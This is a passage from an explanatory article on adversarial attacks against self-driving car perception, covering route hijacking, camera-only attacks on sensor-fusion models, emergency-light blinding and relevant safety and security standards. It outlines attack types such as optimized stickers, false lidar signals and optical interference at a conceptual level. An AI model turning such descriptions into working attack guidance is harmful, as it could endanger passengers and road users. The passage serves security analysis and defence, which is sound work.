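Route hijacking reverses the usual comparison between cars with drivers and robotaxis, because a driver would probably notice the car ignoring a planned turn, while a passenger in an unfamiliar city might not. Sun and colleagues describe this risk to passengers and cite Waymo's and Baidu's robotaxis, but neither of the models they attacked is one of those companies' systems.

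### Other cameras, radar, lidar and maps

A second sensor helps only if the attack doesn't affect it and the software gives it enough weight. Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian in 5% of encounters and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, misses one in 2%, independently of each other. Software that accepts a detection from either sensor misses 0.1%. If an attack blinds the camera completely, the figure rises to 2%, the miss rate of lidar alone. If the software requires both sensors to agree, it misses every pedestrian during the same attack.

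The trade-off reverses when an attacker makes the camera detect a false object. Software that acts on a detection from either sensor will brake for anything the camera detects, while software that requires both sensors to agree will brake for the false object only if the attacker also deceives the lidar. Neither rule is therefore best against both attacks that hide real objects and attacks that create false ones.

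Many newer driving models learn in training how to combine their sensors instead of following an explicit rule. *AD²* tested two of them, Transfuser and Interfuser, in simulation. Both use cameras and lidar, but the attacks changed only the camera images, with simulated blur, colored strips or digitally added ghost objects. The models' driving scores fell by up to 99%, and even intermittent attacks were enough to cause severe failures.

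The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. A car that completes 80% of the route, hits one vehicle (× 0.6) and runs one red light (× 0.7) scores about 34. A car that stops safely after 1% of the route and stays there scores 1. A 99% drop could therefore mean a crash or a standstill, which are very different outcomes for people nearby. The test also covered only one 1,130 m route in dense traffic. Still, the result is good evidence that installing a lidar doesn't by itself protect a car whose software has learned to depend on its cameras.

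Which sensor can help depends on what the attacker falsifies. Radar and lidar can detect a car that a pattern has hidden from the camera, but the car would normally need a map or another camera to check a speed limit. A second camera helps little against a bold poster that both cameras can see. In the route-hijacking attack, radar and lidar would correctly detect a car ahead, so they would not reveal the attack. Comparing the car's satellite position with its planned route would be more useful, and Sun and colleagues suggest combining such checks.

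Attackers can also target several sensors at once. Sun and colleagues cite work in which physical changes caused matching errors in camera and lidar data, and other work that shaped false lidar signals to agree with the camera. These attacks need more equipment and preparation, so redundant sensors make attacks harder even where they don't prevent them. Kühr and colleagues mention roadside units that transmit a sign's meaning digitally, and consider the possible security benefit underexplored. Such transmissions would also need protection against forgery.

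### Accident or attack

Feldman and colleagues treat the effect of emergency lights as both a safety problem and a means of attack. In their accidental scenario, a police car has stopped on the road at night for ordinary reasons. In their deliberate scenario, an attacker switches on similar lights, either to disturb any passing cars or to target a particular car as it approaches. They compare the effect to Rowhammer, a reliability flaw in computer memory that attackers later learned to exploit.

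When the researchers reported their findings, Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment are outside the scope of our bug bounty program". A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, so the reply concerns what Tesla pays for and doesn't show whether its safety engineers took up the problem.

Industry standards make a similar distinction. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle a situation, such as camera errors caused by a real ambulance. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. Safety engineers are therefore responsible for a stop sign covered in graffiti, while security engineers are responsible for one with a sticker optimized to fool the detector, even if the detector fails in the same way.

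Rarity matters less in security analysis than in safety analysis. A safety engineer asks how often a dangerous situation occurs and may accept one that is rare enough, but an attacker can create the situation on purpose and choose the darkest stretch of road for it. It is sensible to analyze the PaniCar failure as both a safety problem and a security problem, since a detector retrained to cope with flashing lights would help with both.

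UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. Manufacturers must run a cybersecurity management system and show that they have assessed and treated the risks to each vehicle type. The UN's vehicle-rules forum planned to adopt a separate regulation for automated driving systems in 2026. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but NHTSA can seek a recall for a safety defect. In its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs and blinded cameras. Both systems are changing, so later amendments may apply.

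People have deliberately interfered with automated cars on public roads, but by simpler means than optimized patterns. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The activists needed no knowledge of the recognition model, and because the cones were real objects, the cars' normal safety response was enough to stop them. The 16 Tesla crashes that prompted the PaniCar study were accidental, since they involved actual emergency vehicles.

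An optical attack would be harder to confirm than a sticker left on a sign, because light from a lamp leaves no physical trace and compression may have erased a faint pattern from the saved video. Investigators would ideally have the uncompressed frames and exposure settings from the seconds before a crash, but an ordinary dashcam file does not contain them.
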